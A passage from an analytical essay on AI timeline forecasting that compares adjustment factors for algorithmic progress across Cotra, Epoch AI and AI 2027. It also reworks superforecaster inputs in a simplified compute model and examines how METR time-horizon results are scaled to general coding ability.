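Another explicit number appeared in May 2025, in rough notes for a revision of the timelines behind AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The forecaster began with language models, for which the compute needed to reach a fixed score was typically falling 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year on text prediction and tests of general knowledge, and more than tenfold on mathematics and coding. Comparisons between models trained with equal compute suggested about fourfold a year, but very few such comparisons were available. The forecaster gave mathematics and coding only a little weight and settled on 4× a year overall. That weighting is a judgment about which narrow results matter for general progress, though the notes give no separate factor for it.

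The stated adjustment came next. None of these measurements seemed to capture innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run, so the forecaster guessed that the true rate was a third higher. In the yearly multiple, the increase applies to the exponent:

4^(4/3) ≈ 6.3

The rate rises from 0.60 to 0.80 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, so the halving time falls from 6 months to 4.5. That is an adjustment factor of 0.75, in the opposite direction from Cotra's.

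The forecaster was highly uncertain about the size of this correction and gave the example of the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which developers had made years earlier.

The table puts the forecasts in common units. Forecasters stated only two of the factors, and the others come from comparing a forecaster's chosen rate with the evidence cited for it.

| Forecast | Starting halving time (months) | Halving time used (months) | Adjustment factor |
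|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach, Epoch AI | 9 | 13.6 | 1.5, stated |
| Takeoff model, Open Philanthropy | 10 or 16 | about 12 | 1.2 or 0.75, implied |
| *GATE* | 9 to 16 | about 12 | 1.3 to 0.7, implied |
| Eth and Davidson | 8 | about 6 | 0.75, implied |
| AI 2027 revision | 6 | 4.5 | 0.75, stated |

The halving time in the AI 2027 revision is less than a fifth of Cotra's shortest, 24 months. If Cotra started from ImageNet's 16 months, she multiplied it by 1.5, while the revision multiplied its starting value of 6 months by 0.75. Her factor would then be twice the revision's, and her starting value 2.7 times as long. The choice of starting data therefore accounts for more of the gap than the adjustments do, even though the adjustments went in opposite directions.

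## How far do timelines move when the adjustment changes?

Hadshar put forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament into Cotra's model and ran it both without an adjustment factor and with a factor of 1.7. She concluded that the factor "does not significantly shift model outputs". That seems right for her inputs, but the result depends on the low ceilings in Cotra's model and on very slow growth in physical compute. The factor matters considerably more when either of those changes.

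### What the superforecasters predicted

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters. Participants exchanged written arguments in teams and gave 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentile forecasts for each question. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the three questions Hadshar used, which covered the price of computation, spending on the largest AI experiment, and ImageNet.

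For the ImageNet question, superforecasters estimated how many times more efficient training would be than AlexNet's by the end of 2024 and of 2030. One team extended Hernandez and Brown's trend, a 44-fold gain in seven years, and got 382-fold by 2024 and 9,768-fold by 2030, which is a 26-fold gain between the two dates. The halving time of 1.6 years that Hadshar inferred from the median answers implies only about a 13-fold gain over the same period, so the typical superforecaster expected progress to slow. The teams suggested several reasons: researchers had turned to very large models, learning to classify images might require a minimum amount of computation, and nobody seemed to be submitting new entries to OpenAI's efficiency leaderboard.

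The superforecasters' 1.6 years is about 20% longer than the historical 16 months, and multiplying it by 1.7 makes it about twice the historical figure.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters, median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ (2020), 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2022) | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Halving time of compute price (years) | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
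| Largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Doubling time of spending (years) | 2.5 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Algorithmic halving time (years) | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Probability by 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| Probability by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| Probability by 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |

Each probability is the chance that the compute needed for TAI is attainable, and none of the superforecaster columns includes an adjustment factor. The median inputs give a median TAI date of about 2090, compared with Cotra's 2050. Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution of compute requirements because the tournament had no question about it.

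### The effect of a factor of 1.7

With the factor, the superforecasters' median halving time becomes 2.72 years, and their range of 1.5 to 3.4 years becomes 2.55 to 5.78. A simplified copy of the model shows roughly how much this changes the probabilities. It uses the tournament's inputs, Cotra's ceilings, and a bell curve for each anchor, centred on Cotra's median with a standard deviation of three OOM. It weights the anchors as she does: 5% for lifetime, 20% for short horizon, 10% for genome, 30% for medium horizon, 15% for long horizon and 10% for evolution. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that none of the anchors requires enough compute.

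The width of three orders of magnitude is a guess, but it brings the copy within four percentage points of all nine superforecaster probabilities in the table above. For the median inputs, the copy gives the following results.

| Year | Hadshar, no factor | Copy, no factor | Copy, factor of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| 2040 | – | 11% | 9% |
| 2050 | 20% | 18% | 17% |
| 2100 | 60% | 64% | 64% |

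The last column is an estimate from the copy, not output from the Institute's own spreadsheet, but it agrees with Hadshar's conclusion. The factor lowers the probability by at most two or three percentage points, around 2040, and has no effect by the end of the century. With the most conservative inputs, it lowers the 2050 probability from about 7% to 5%, which is also a small change in percentage points but more than a quarter of the original probability.

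### Wide requirements and low ceilings

Slowing algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.7 for decades has little effect on timelines, which may seem odd. Lengthening the halving time from 1.6 to 2.72 years reduces progress from 0.188 to 0.111 OOM a year. From 2025 to 2050, the difference adds up to about 1.9 OOM, or a factor of almost 90 in effective compute.

Part of the explanation is that Cotra's requirements distribution spans some 22 OOM. If the probability were spread evenly over that range, each OOM would hold about 4.5% of it, and losing 1.9 OOM would lower the probability of TAI by about nine points. That is nearly half of the 20% in the unadjusted forecast, which most people would call a significant shift, so the width alone can't explain the result.

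Cotra's ceilings of 2 to 5 orders of magnitude explain most of the rest. If progress continues at a constant pace from 2025 until it reaches the ceiling, the faster version stops early and the slower version catches up.

| Ceiling (OOM) | Reached with 1.6 years | Reached with 2.72 years | OOM lost to the factor in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2036 | 2043 | 0 |
| 3 | 2041 | 2052 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2046 | 2061 | 1.2 |
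| 5 | 2052 | 2070 | 1.9 |

By 2050 the factor makes no difference to the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, for which Cotra capped algorithmic progress at 2 OOM. It reduces algorithmic progress by 0.2 OOM for the genome and medium-horizon anchors. The full 1.9 OOM reduction applies only to the evolution anchor, where it hardly matters because the superforecasters' inputs give about 10²⁸ physical FLOP in 2050, while the anchor's median is 10³⁶ even after all the algorithmic progress Cotra allowed.

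After 2070 the two versions are identical for every anchor. The probability of 60% by 2100 and the median date of about 2090 therefore could not have moved. (If progress slows down gradually as it approaches the ceiling, a small difference lasts somewhat longer.)

With the ceilings removed from the simplified copy, the probability by 2050 is 33% with no factor and 19% with a factor of 1.7. The factor now lowers the probability by 14 points instead of one, although the requirements distribution is as wide as before.

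### A rule for the length of the wait

For a forecaster with a single compute requirement in mind, the effect of the factor follows from a short formula. Let *G* be the gap in OOM between the requirement and the effective compute available today. Let *c* be the growth of physical compute from spending and hardware together, *a* the narrow rate of algorithmic progress, both in OOM per year, and *f* the adjustment factor. Dividing the gap by the total rate of growth gives the wait in years:

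wait = *G* / (*c* + *a*/*f*)

The sensitivity of the wait to the factor is the percentage by which the wait grows when *f* grows by 1%. Differentiating the logarithm of the wait with respect to the logarithm of *f* gives

sensitivity = (*a*/*f*) / (*c* + *a*/*f*)

This is the share of total growth that comes from algorithms. If algorithms provide half of the growth, a 10% increase in the factor lengthens the wait by about 5%. This percentage doesn't depend on the gap *G*, so it is the same for near and distant forecasts.

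The sensitivity falls as the change in the adjustment factor gets larger, because slower algorithmic progress provides a smaller share of the growth. The table shows the exact effect of changing the factor from 1 to another value, for different starting shares.

| New factor | Algorithms provide 25% of growth | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 8% shorter wait | 14% shorter | 20% shorter |
| 1.5 | 9% longer | 20% longer | 33% longer |
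| 1.7 | 11% longer | 26% longer | 45% longer |
| 3 | 20% longer | 50% longer | 100% longer |

Suppose the gap is 8 OOM. If price halves and spending doubles every 2.5 years, as in Cotra, *c* = 0.24, and a narrow halving time of 14 months gives *a* = 0.258. Raising the adjustment factor from 1 to 1.7 then increases the wait from 16 years to 20. With rates closer to those of recent years (*c* = 0.556 and *a* = 0.477), the wait increases from 7.7 years to 9.6. The percentage increase is similar in the two cases, 27% and 24%, but the delay is over four years in the first and under two in the second.

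By this rule, the tournament's forecast should have been unusually sensitive to the adjustment. The superforecasters expected spending and hardware together to add only 0.109 OOM a year, so algorithms provided 63% of the growth. An adjustment factor of 1.7 should have lengthened every wait by about 35%.

The ceiling changes that. If *L* is the largest possible algorithmic gain, physical compute must cover at least *G* − *L* by itself, and

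wait = the longer of *G* / (*c* + *a*/*f*) and (*G* − *L*) / *c*

In the tournament's version of the model, the largest training run of 2025 uses about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 5.6 orders of magnitude (OOM) below the short-horizon anchor's median of 10³¹ FLOP. Without a ceiling on algorithmic progress, closing that gap would take 19 years with no adjustment factor and about 26 years with a factor of 1.7. Cotra's ceiling limits the contribution of algorithmic progress to 2 OOM, so physical compute has to grow by the other 3.6 OOM, which takes 33 years at the superforecasters' pace. The factor slows only algorithmic progress, so a factor of 1.7 leaves the wait at 33 years, and the factor would have to exceed 3.1 to lengthen it.

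### Faster growth in compute

A ceiling on algorithmic progress keeps the adjustment factor from affecting the timeline only if physical compute grows slowly enough for algorithms to reach the ceiling before TAI arrives. With Cotra's 2022 figures for spending and hardware, the largest training run of 2025 uses 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, only 3.4 OOM short of the same requirement. TAI then arrives after about 7 years with ImageNet's halving time of 16 months, and after 10 years with the three-year halving time that Cotra chose for this anchor. Her adjustment adds nearly three years because TAI arrives before the ceiling takes effect.

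The factor's effect on the full forecast also depends on the spending and hardware inputs. In the simplified copy, replacing the superforecasters' values for these inputs with Cotra's 2022 figures, while keeping their algorithmic halving time, gives a 40% probability by 2040. The factor of 1.7 lowers this to 33%, a drop of about seven points, compared with two or three under the superforecasters' inputs. The ceilings and the requirements distribution are the same in both cases.

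The superforecasters' forecasts of compute growth soon proved too low. Hadshar noted in 2023 that Epoch AI's estimate of computation per dollar was already outside their 90% interval for 2024. Epoch AI also estimated that GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train in 2022, more than the superforecasters' median of $35 million for the largest run by the end of 2024. Hadshar's robustness check holds for the tournament's inputs, but those inputs assume much slower growth in compute than has occurred.

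### Spending, prices and requirements

Even where the adjustment factor matters, other inputs usually matter more. The table starts from the superforecasters' median inputs in the simplified copy, which give 18% by 2050, and changes one input at a time. The spending and price changes replace the tournament's values with Cotra's.

| Change | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic halving time from 1.6 to 2.72 years | 17% |
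| All compute requirements lowered by 1 OOM | 25% |
| Price halving time from 4.1 to 2.5 years | 27% |
| Largest run in 2025 from $35 million to $1 billion | 29% |
| Doubling time of spending from 8.4 to 2.5 years | 34% |
| All compute requirements lowered by 3 OOM | 42% |

The order agrees with Hadshar, who found that the doubling time of spending contributed most to the difference between the tournament's outputs and Cotra's. The price halving time also mattered a lot. Neither has a ceiling as low as the one on algorithms, so a difference in either keeps growing for most of the century.

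The distribution over compute requirements can move timelines much more than the adjustment or the spending forecast, because people disagree about it by many orders of magnitude. Hadshar warned that Cotra's model is very sensitive to this distribution, and that with low enough requirements, even the superforecasters' inputs are consistent with very short timelines. In that case, neither the adjustment nor the spending forecast makes much difference, because the largest training runs are already close to the requirement.

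The superforecasters probably wouldn't have accepted the distribution. With their inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070. A survey at the end of the tournament defined TAI as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. Their median answer was 3.75%, and no plausible adjustment factor would bring the model's estimate down that far.

### The same forecasts in Epoch AI's model

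A month after the first comparison, *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) put the tournament's forecasts into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, where algorithmic progress mattered much more.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (OOM per year) | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% |
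| Median year for TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

The experts are the tournament's other 89 participants, who specialised in AI or in other subjects related to existential risk. Hadshar found that spending growth affected the output most, "closely followed" by the rate of algorithmic progress. The starting level of spending had very little effect. The exact ranking warrants some caution because the post lists Epoch AI's default rate of algorithmic progress as 0.21 to 0.65 in one table and 0.35 to 0.75 in another. The model's output also varies from run to run, and each date is an average of five runs.

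Algorithms mattered more here partly because the input changed more. The middle of Epoch AI's range is nearly three times the middle of the superforecasters' range, so switching changes the rate as much as an adjustment factor of almost 3. The ceiling is also less restrictive. At the default rate, and after Epoch AI's domain transfer multiplier, algorithms have gained only about 3.4 OOM by the median year of 2036, compared with a median ceiling of 5.2 OOM, so the ceiling has little effect for most of the forecast.

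The two comparisons also treat the adjustment differently. Epoch AI's model applies its domain transfer multiplier to whatever narrow rate the user enters, so it adjusted the superforecasters' ImageNet answers, which the main analysis with Cotra's model did not. The answers may also have been adjusted a second time by accident. Their median of 1.6 years is 0.19 OOM a year, close to the top of their range, but the model takes only the two ends of the range, and the middle is about 0.14. Entering the range instead of the median therefore slowed progress by a further factor of 1.3 or 1.4.

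### What a single value hides

The formula for the wait also gives a rough idea of how much Hobbhahn's complaint about overconfidence from fixed values matters.

In the earlier example, the gap is 8 OOM, *c* = 0.24 and *a* = 0.258. Epoch AI's poll gives a distribution for the adjustment factor with a median of 1.5 and an 80% interval from 0.8 to 2.8. The wait is 19 years at the median factor, 14 years at the low end of the interval and 24 years at the high end. Fixing the factor at 1.5 would give only the 19-year estimate.

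How much the missing ten years matter depends on how uncertain everything else is. If the compute requirement has a standard deviation of 3 OOM, as each anchor does in the simplified copy, that uncertainty alone gives the wait an 80% interval of about 19 years. Adding the factor's uncertainty widens the interval by only about an eighth, assuming the two are independent. If the standard deviation is 1 OOM, the interval is about 6 years, and adding the factor's uncertainty nearly doubles it. Hobbhahn's point is right in principle, but it matters less for Cotra's forecast than for a forecast by someone who thinks they know roughly how much compute TAI needs.

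Hadshar handled uncertainty differently, running the model once with all the aggressive answers and once with all the conservative ones. She describes the results as equivalent to a 90% interval for the median estimate. The range is probably wider than that, because hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress would rarely all reach their 5% extremes together unless they were strongly correlated.

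*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as dependent on growth in compute. It forecasts the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the model, using OpenAI's projection of its own compute, AI systems reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks 7 years later than they would if the time-horizon trend simply continued.

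If *a* is proportional to *c*, slower spending lengthens the wait by reducing both. In the 8 OOM example with no adjustment, halving *c* increases the wait from 16 years to 21 if *a* stays fixed, and to 32 if *a* halves too. The extra 11 years are more than twice the delay caused by an adjustment factor of 1.7 in the original example.

A link this strong would also make the tournament's inputs hard to combine, because the superforecasters expected compute to grow slowly and algorithms to improve quickly. At the recent rates used above, algorithms gain about 0.86 OOM for each OOM of physical compute. If that ratio held at the superforecasters' compute growth of 0.109 OOM a year, the algorithmic halving time would be 3.2 years. That is twice as long as their forecast for ImageNet and longer than the 2.72 years in the robustness check.

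## How are results on one kind of task scaled up to general ability?

In the tournament's forecast, lowering the compute requirement moved the date much further than slowing algorithmic progress did. Forecasters often set such a requirement by measuring one kind of task and multiplying the result by a level factor. Roboticists did this decades ago, and current forecasts of AI that can automate programming still depend on it.

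### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. He estimated that the retina processes about ten images a second and looks for edges or movement at a million points in each. A vision program needed about 100 computer instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take

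100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for general human ability. Moravec thought nobody would tie up a supercomputer costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person, so he looked for the year in which this much computation would cost about $1,000. At the pace of the late 1990s, that would be in the 2020s.

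The level factor here is 100,000. Using it means assuming that a given volume of brain does about as much computation as the same volume of retina, and that programmers can imitate the rest of the brain as efficiently as they imitate edge detection. Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the whole brain. The estimate is consistent with Deep Blue's win if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec found plausible. But a third or a three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible, so the estimate could be ten times too high or too low and still pass this check.

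An error in a level factor moves the date by

delay = doubling time × log₂(error)

A tenfold error in the ratio equals 3.3 doublings of computation per dollar. This moves the date by five years if doubling takes 18 months, as Moravec reports for the 1980s, or by a little over three years at the 12-month pace he saw in the late 1990s.

Larger errors are possible. Grace (2015) cites an estimate by Sandberg and Bostrom of 10¹⁸ operations per second for emulating the brain as a network of spiking neurons, about 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Closing that gap would take 13 doublings, or 20 years at 18 months each. But the two estimates are for different projects, since Moravec had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what large groups of neurons do without simulating each neuron.

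Moravec later postponed his date, but for a different reason. According to Grace, in 2009 he put a home computer at 10,000 MIPS and expected to need another 20 or 30 years, apparently because prices were falling more slowly. He seems to have kept his target of 100 million MIPS and changed only the expected rate of growth. That target was 13 doublings away, so his new dates imply a doubling time of 18 to 27 months.

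### METR's time horizon

The most widely used measurement in current forecasts comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, records how long they take, and runs AI systems on the same tasks. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the system will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

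METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can score them. The people METR times on these tasks are new to the code, so *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer.

Even within this set, the horizon depends on how often a system has to succeed. METR models the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t* as

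chance of success = σ(*β* × log₂(*h*/*t*))

where *h* is the 50% horizon, σ is the logistic function and *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Its average value in METR's tests is about 0.6. For an 80% chance, *β* × log₂(*h*/*t*) has to equal ln 4, or 1.39, so the task must be 2.3 doublings shorter than *h*. That is a factor of five, the same gap that Kwa, West and colleagues found in their data.

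A task would have to be about 200 times shorter than *h* for a 99% chance of success. A forecaster who demands 99% reliability instead of 50% therefore adds 7.7 doublings, which take two and a half years if each doubling takes four months, or four and a half years if each takes seven. Nobody can check this against data yet. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

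METR has also been running out of long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and, using older results for the early years, found the same long-run doubling time of 196 days. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. It had added no other model by early September. Forecasters predicting when AI will handle tasks lasting months or years are extrapolating well beyond what METR can measure.

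### Horizons on other kinds of task

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks, mostly from published scores and rougher estimates of how long the tasks take people.

| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
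| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | – |

Video length hardly affects how difficult the questions are, so a time horizon for video questions is of little use to a forecaster. METR had already seen models score well above 50% on hour-long videos.

Computer use fits a level factor well. A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which AI systems would cross in 21 to 27 months at four months per doubling. METR put computer use about two years behind the leading domains. The gap may partly reflect clumsy tools. The paper on OSWorld, one of the two benchmarks, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. OSWorld's tasks are short. Epoch AI reported that people solved about 73% of them, with a median time of 112 seconds, when the best AI systems solved a little over 40%.

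A level factor cannot describe self-driving, where the rate of progress was slower than in software. A hundredfold improvement takes a little over two years if the horizon doubles every four months, but 11 years if it doubles every 20 months. A forecaster who applied a fixed level factor to software results to predict self-driving would therefore be more wrong each year.

METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slowing. But it had chosen existing benchmarks, and people may tend to create benchmarks where they expect progress. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the nine benchmarks hardly test. METR says it doesn't know the size of the gap between benchmarks and real work, or whether real work is harder by a constant factor or AI improves at it at a different rate.

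### Messier work and stricter scoring

Some evidence comes from METR's own task collection, where Kwa, West and colleagues found that AI systems had much lower success on "messier" tasks, which have less structure. In *Timelines Forecast*, the forecast behind AI 2027, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) expressed this gap as a time lag. On tasks shorter than an hour, the best success rate on messier tasks was about 60%, reached in February 2025, 15 months after AI systems had passed that level on tidier tasks. On tasks longer than an hour, the best rate on messier tasks was only about 10%, and the lag was seven months.

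These lags are equivalent to level factors of about 4 and 2 if the doubling time is seven months, or 13 and 3 if it is four months. The lags are based on the best scores of a few models, and two points are too few to show whether the gap is closing.

Automatic scoring creates another gap between benchmark scores and general ability. METR reports that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead. In one METR follow-up, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. Some changes broke a project's conventions or unrelated code, and others did not fix the bug.

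The level factor this implies depends on the reliability required. Suppose reviewers reject half of the passing work at every task length. For 25% of a system's work to survive review, 50% has to pass the tests. With *β* at 0.6, that requires tasks 3.6 times shorter than the length at which 25% would pass. For 40% to survive, 80% has to pass, and the factor is about 8. For 50% to survive, all of it has to pass, but METR's formula doesn't give a 100% pass rate at any task length.

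The correction can also lengthen the horizon. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and possibly more than 100 times. Its author had expected a factor of about 4. METR's tasks therefore fall somewhere in the middle of the range of software tasks, and a forecaster has to decide which end of that range matters more for automating software work.

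### How AI 2027 set the target

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic use two methods to forecast when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. They define this as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer, each working 30 times as fast. One method uses a single large level factor, and the other uses a list of smaller gaps.

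The simpler method extends METR's trend until the horizon reaches a required length. It starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, with a median doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a six-month horizon on real work, timed against the best people. He raised this to ten years on METR's tasks, a level factor of 20, partly because real work offers poorer feedback and partly because METR's human times are slow. On issues from METR's own code, its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. He noted that familiarity with the code should matter less on long tasks, because a newcomer has time to catch up.

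Jurkovic estimated that the required horizon was only a month and a half. He pointed out that METR's human testers score a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI system might outperform people on many coding tasks long before its horizon reached years. Both forecasters were very unsure. Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

The other method starts from the point when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic listed what such a system would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same.

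| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks of about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 | METR's trend |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 | Lines of code in METR's tasks |
| No outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 | RE-Bench scores with and without repeated attempts |
| Several linked projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 | Judgement |
| Specialised company work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 | Judgement |
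| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 | Past price falls |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 | Judgement |
| Sum of medians (months) | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 | |

Lifland and Jurkovic say they had better data for task length and for cost and speed than for the other gaps. For missing feedback, for example, Lifland guessed that taking away repeated scored attempts would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real work is even harder to evaluate, then by 10% to 50% because a system able to do month-long projects would already have learned much of what it needed. This gave 0.8 to 45 months, with a median of 6.

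Lifland's gaps other than task length and cost add up to 17.6 months. At 4.5 months per doubling, that is a level factor of about 15, close to the 20 he used in the simpler method. This agreement shows that he was consistent but doesn't independently support either number. Jurkovic's gaps give a factor of about 5, and FutureSearch's give about 1,700. Forecasters looking at the same benchmark thus differed by more than two orders of magnitude on how much harder the real job is.

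### When each doubling is faster than the last

The rule that a level factor adds a fixed number of doublings assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Lifland and Jurkovic gave probabilities of 45% and 40%, respectively, to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. They reasoned that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

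With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total time for any number of doublings is then at most

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45 months

The table shows how long it would take to go from a 15-minute horizon to several required horizons, counting 2,000 working hours as a year and assuming no AI help with the research.

| Required horizon | Doublings | Equal doublings (months) | Each 10% shorter (months) |
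|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 | 29 |
| 6 months (Lifland, real work) | 12.0 | 54 | 32 |
| 10 years (Lifland, METR's tasks) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's range) | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |

Lifland's level factor of 20 adds about 19 months if every doubling takes the same time, but only 5 if each doubling is faster than the last. The exact requirement matters little to a forecaster who is confident of acceleration, because the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months and any requirement would be met by then.

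This curve attracted much of the criticism. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025) objected that the curve had neither a strong conceptual justification nor support from existing data, and that the dates for matching the best humans on RE-Bench did not fit the time-horizon trend. Lifland had revised the model in the meantime, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

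The forecasters dropped one argument for acceleration, agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model's typical output, and accepted that it might be better to leave out RE-Bench. They still considered their model the least bad one available and asked what a better one would look like. That is a reasonable answer to someone who needs a forecast, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence for the curve. Lifland and Jurkovic later added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

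Ordinary modelling errors also moved the forecasts. In May 2025 Lifland corrected how the model handled diminishing returns to research, which made the time-horizon method's median forecast 13 months later. In December the forecasters reported a bug in the other method that had exaggerated how much early AI systems would speed up research and shifted its median by about nine months. By comparison, at 4.5 months per doubling, a threefold error in the required horizon would have moved the forecast by seven months.

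### The requirement in the AI Futures model

The same group's December 2025 model drops the list of gaps. Its target is an automated coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* converts METR's trend over time into a trend over effective compute, then extends it until the horizon reaches a required length. The effective compute at that point becomes the requirement, which Cotra's report based on the brain instead. The required length is a single number that has to account for everything METR's tasks leave out.

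Lifland set the required time horizon at about 125 years and Daniel Kokotajlo set it at three years. One commenter called both figures "complete overkill" for automating enough coding that experiments and research judgement become the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed about the 125-year figure. Another commenter thought a very long horizon could make sense as an allowance for tacit knowledge, which METR's self-contained tasks don't require. Kokotajlo was himself unsure, asking "is a 1 month 80% horizon enough? Or do we need 100 years?"

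It isn't clear what such numbers mean. METR points out that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long work involves collaboration. It also notes that reasonable people could extend its task set in different ways and get quite different trends.

With equal doublings, the disagreements so far would move a date by the following amounts.

| Level factor | Where it arises | Doublings | Delay at 4 months each | Delay at 7 months each |
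|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A requirement of three years instead of one | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 5 | 80% reliability instead of 50% | 2.3 | 9 months | 16 months |
| 20 | Lifland's allowance for real work in AI 2027 | 4.3 | 17 months | 30 months |
| 42 | Lifland's requirement instead of Kokotajlo's | 5.4 | 22 months | 38 months |
| 100 | Computer use, at the upper end | 6.6 | 27 months | 47 months |

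In early 2026, Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one, which provides a rough test of the top row. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, about a year and a half earlier. By the simple rule, the cut accounts for between a third and two-thirds of that shift. The forecasters had also switched to METR's newer measurements, added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 to the data, and revised other estimates, so the shift is compatible with the rule but doesn't confirm it.

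The rule probably overstates the effect of the cut, because Kokotajlo's settings assume accelerating growth. In December he had found that a purely exponential trend, with his other settings unchanged, delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months in recent data, the date was 2030 even with an exponential trend. One of the model's builders also tried to push the date to 2040 by changing one setting at a time. Making each doubling need 0.99 times as much progress as the last was enough to do this, but raising the required horizon to the highest value on the model's website was not.

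Later in 2026 the forecasters added two other ways to set the requirement, based on AI companies' revenue and on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They gave uplift the most weight, partly because they were less uncertain about how much uplift an automated coder implies. In a simplified version, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2×, the requirement at 20×, and the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Using the full model's typical requirement of 32× adds only three or four months.

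Much of the uncertainty shifts to the estimate of current uplift. Kokotajlo treated 1.04× as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study whose results METR thought were too low. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4×. Uplift minus one is 0.04 in the study and 3 in the survey, a 75-fold difference, which is 6.2 doublings or about two and a half years.

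## How has the adjustment held up against measured progress?

In the six years since Cotra chose her halving times, several groups have estimated how fast the compute needed to train language models falls. Nearly all found much faster progress than she assumed. Her upward adjustment and her choice of ImageNet as a starting point both contributed to the error.

### Crox and Alexander check the forecasts

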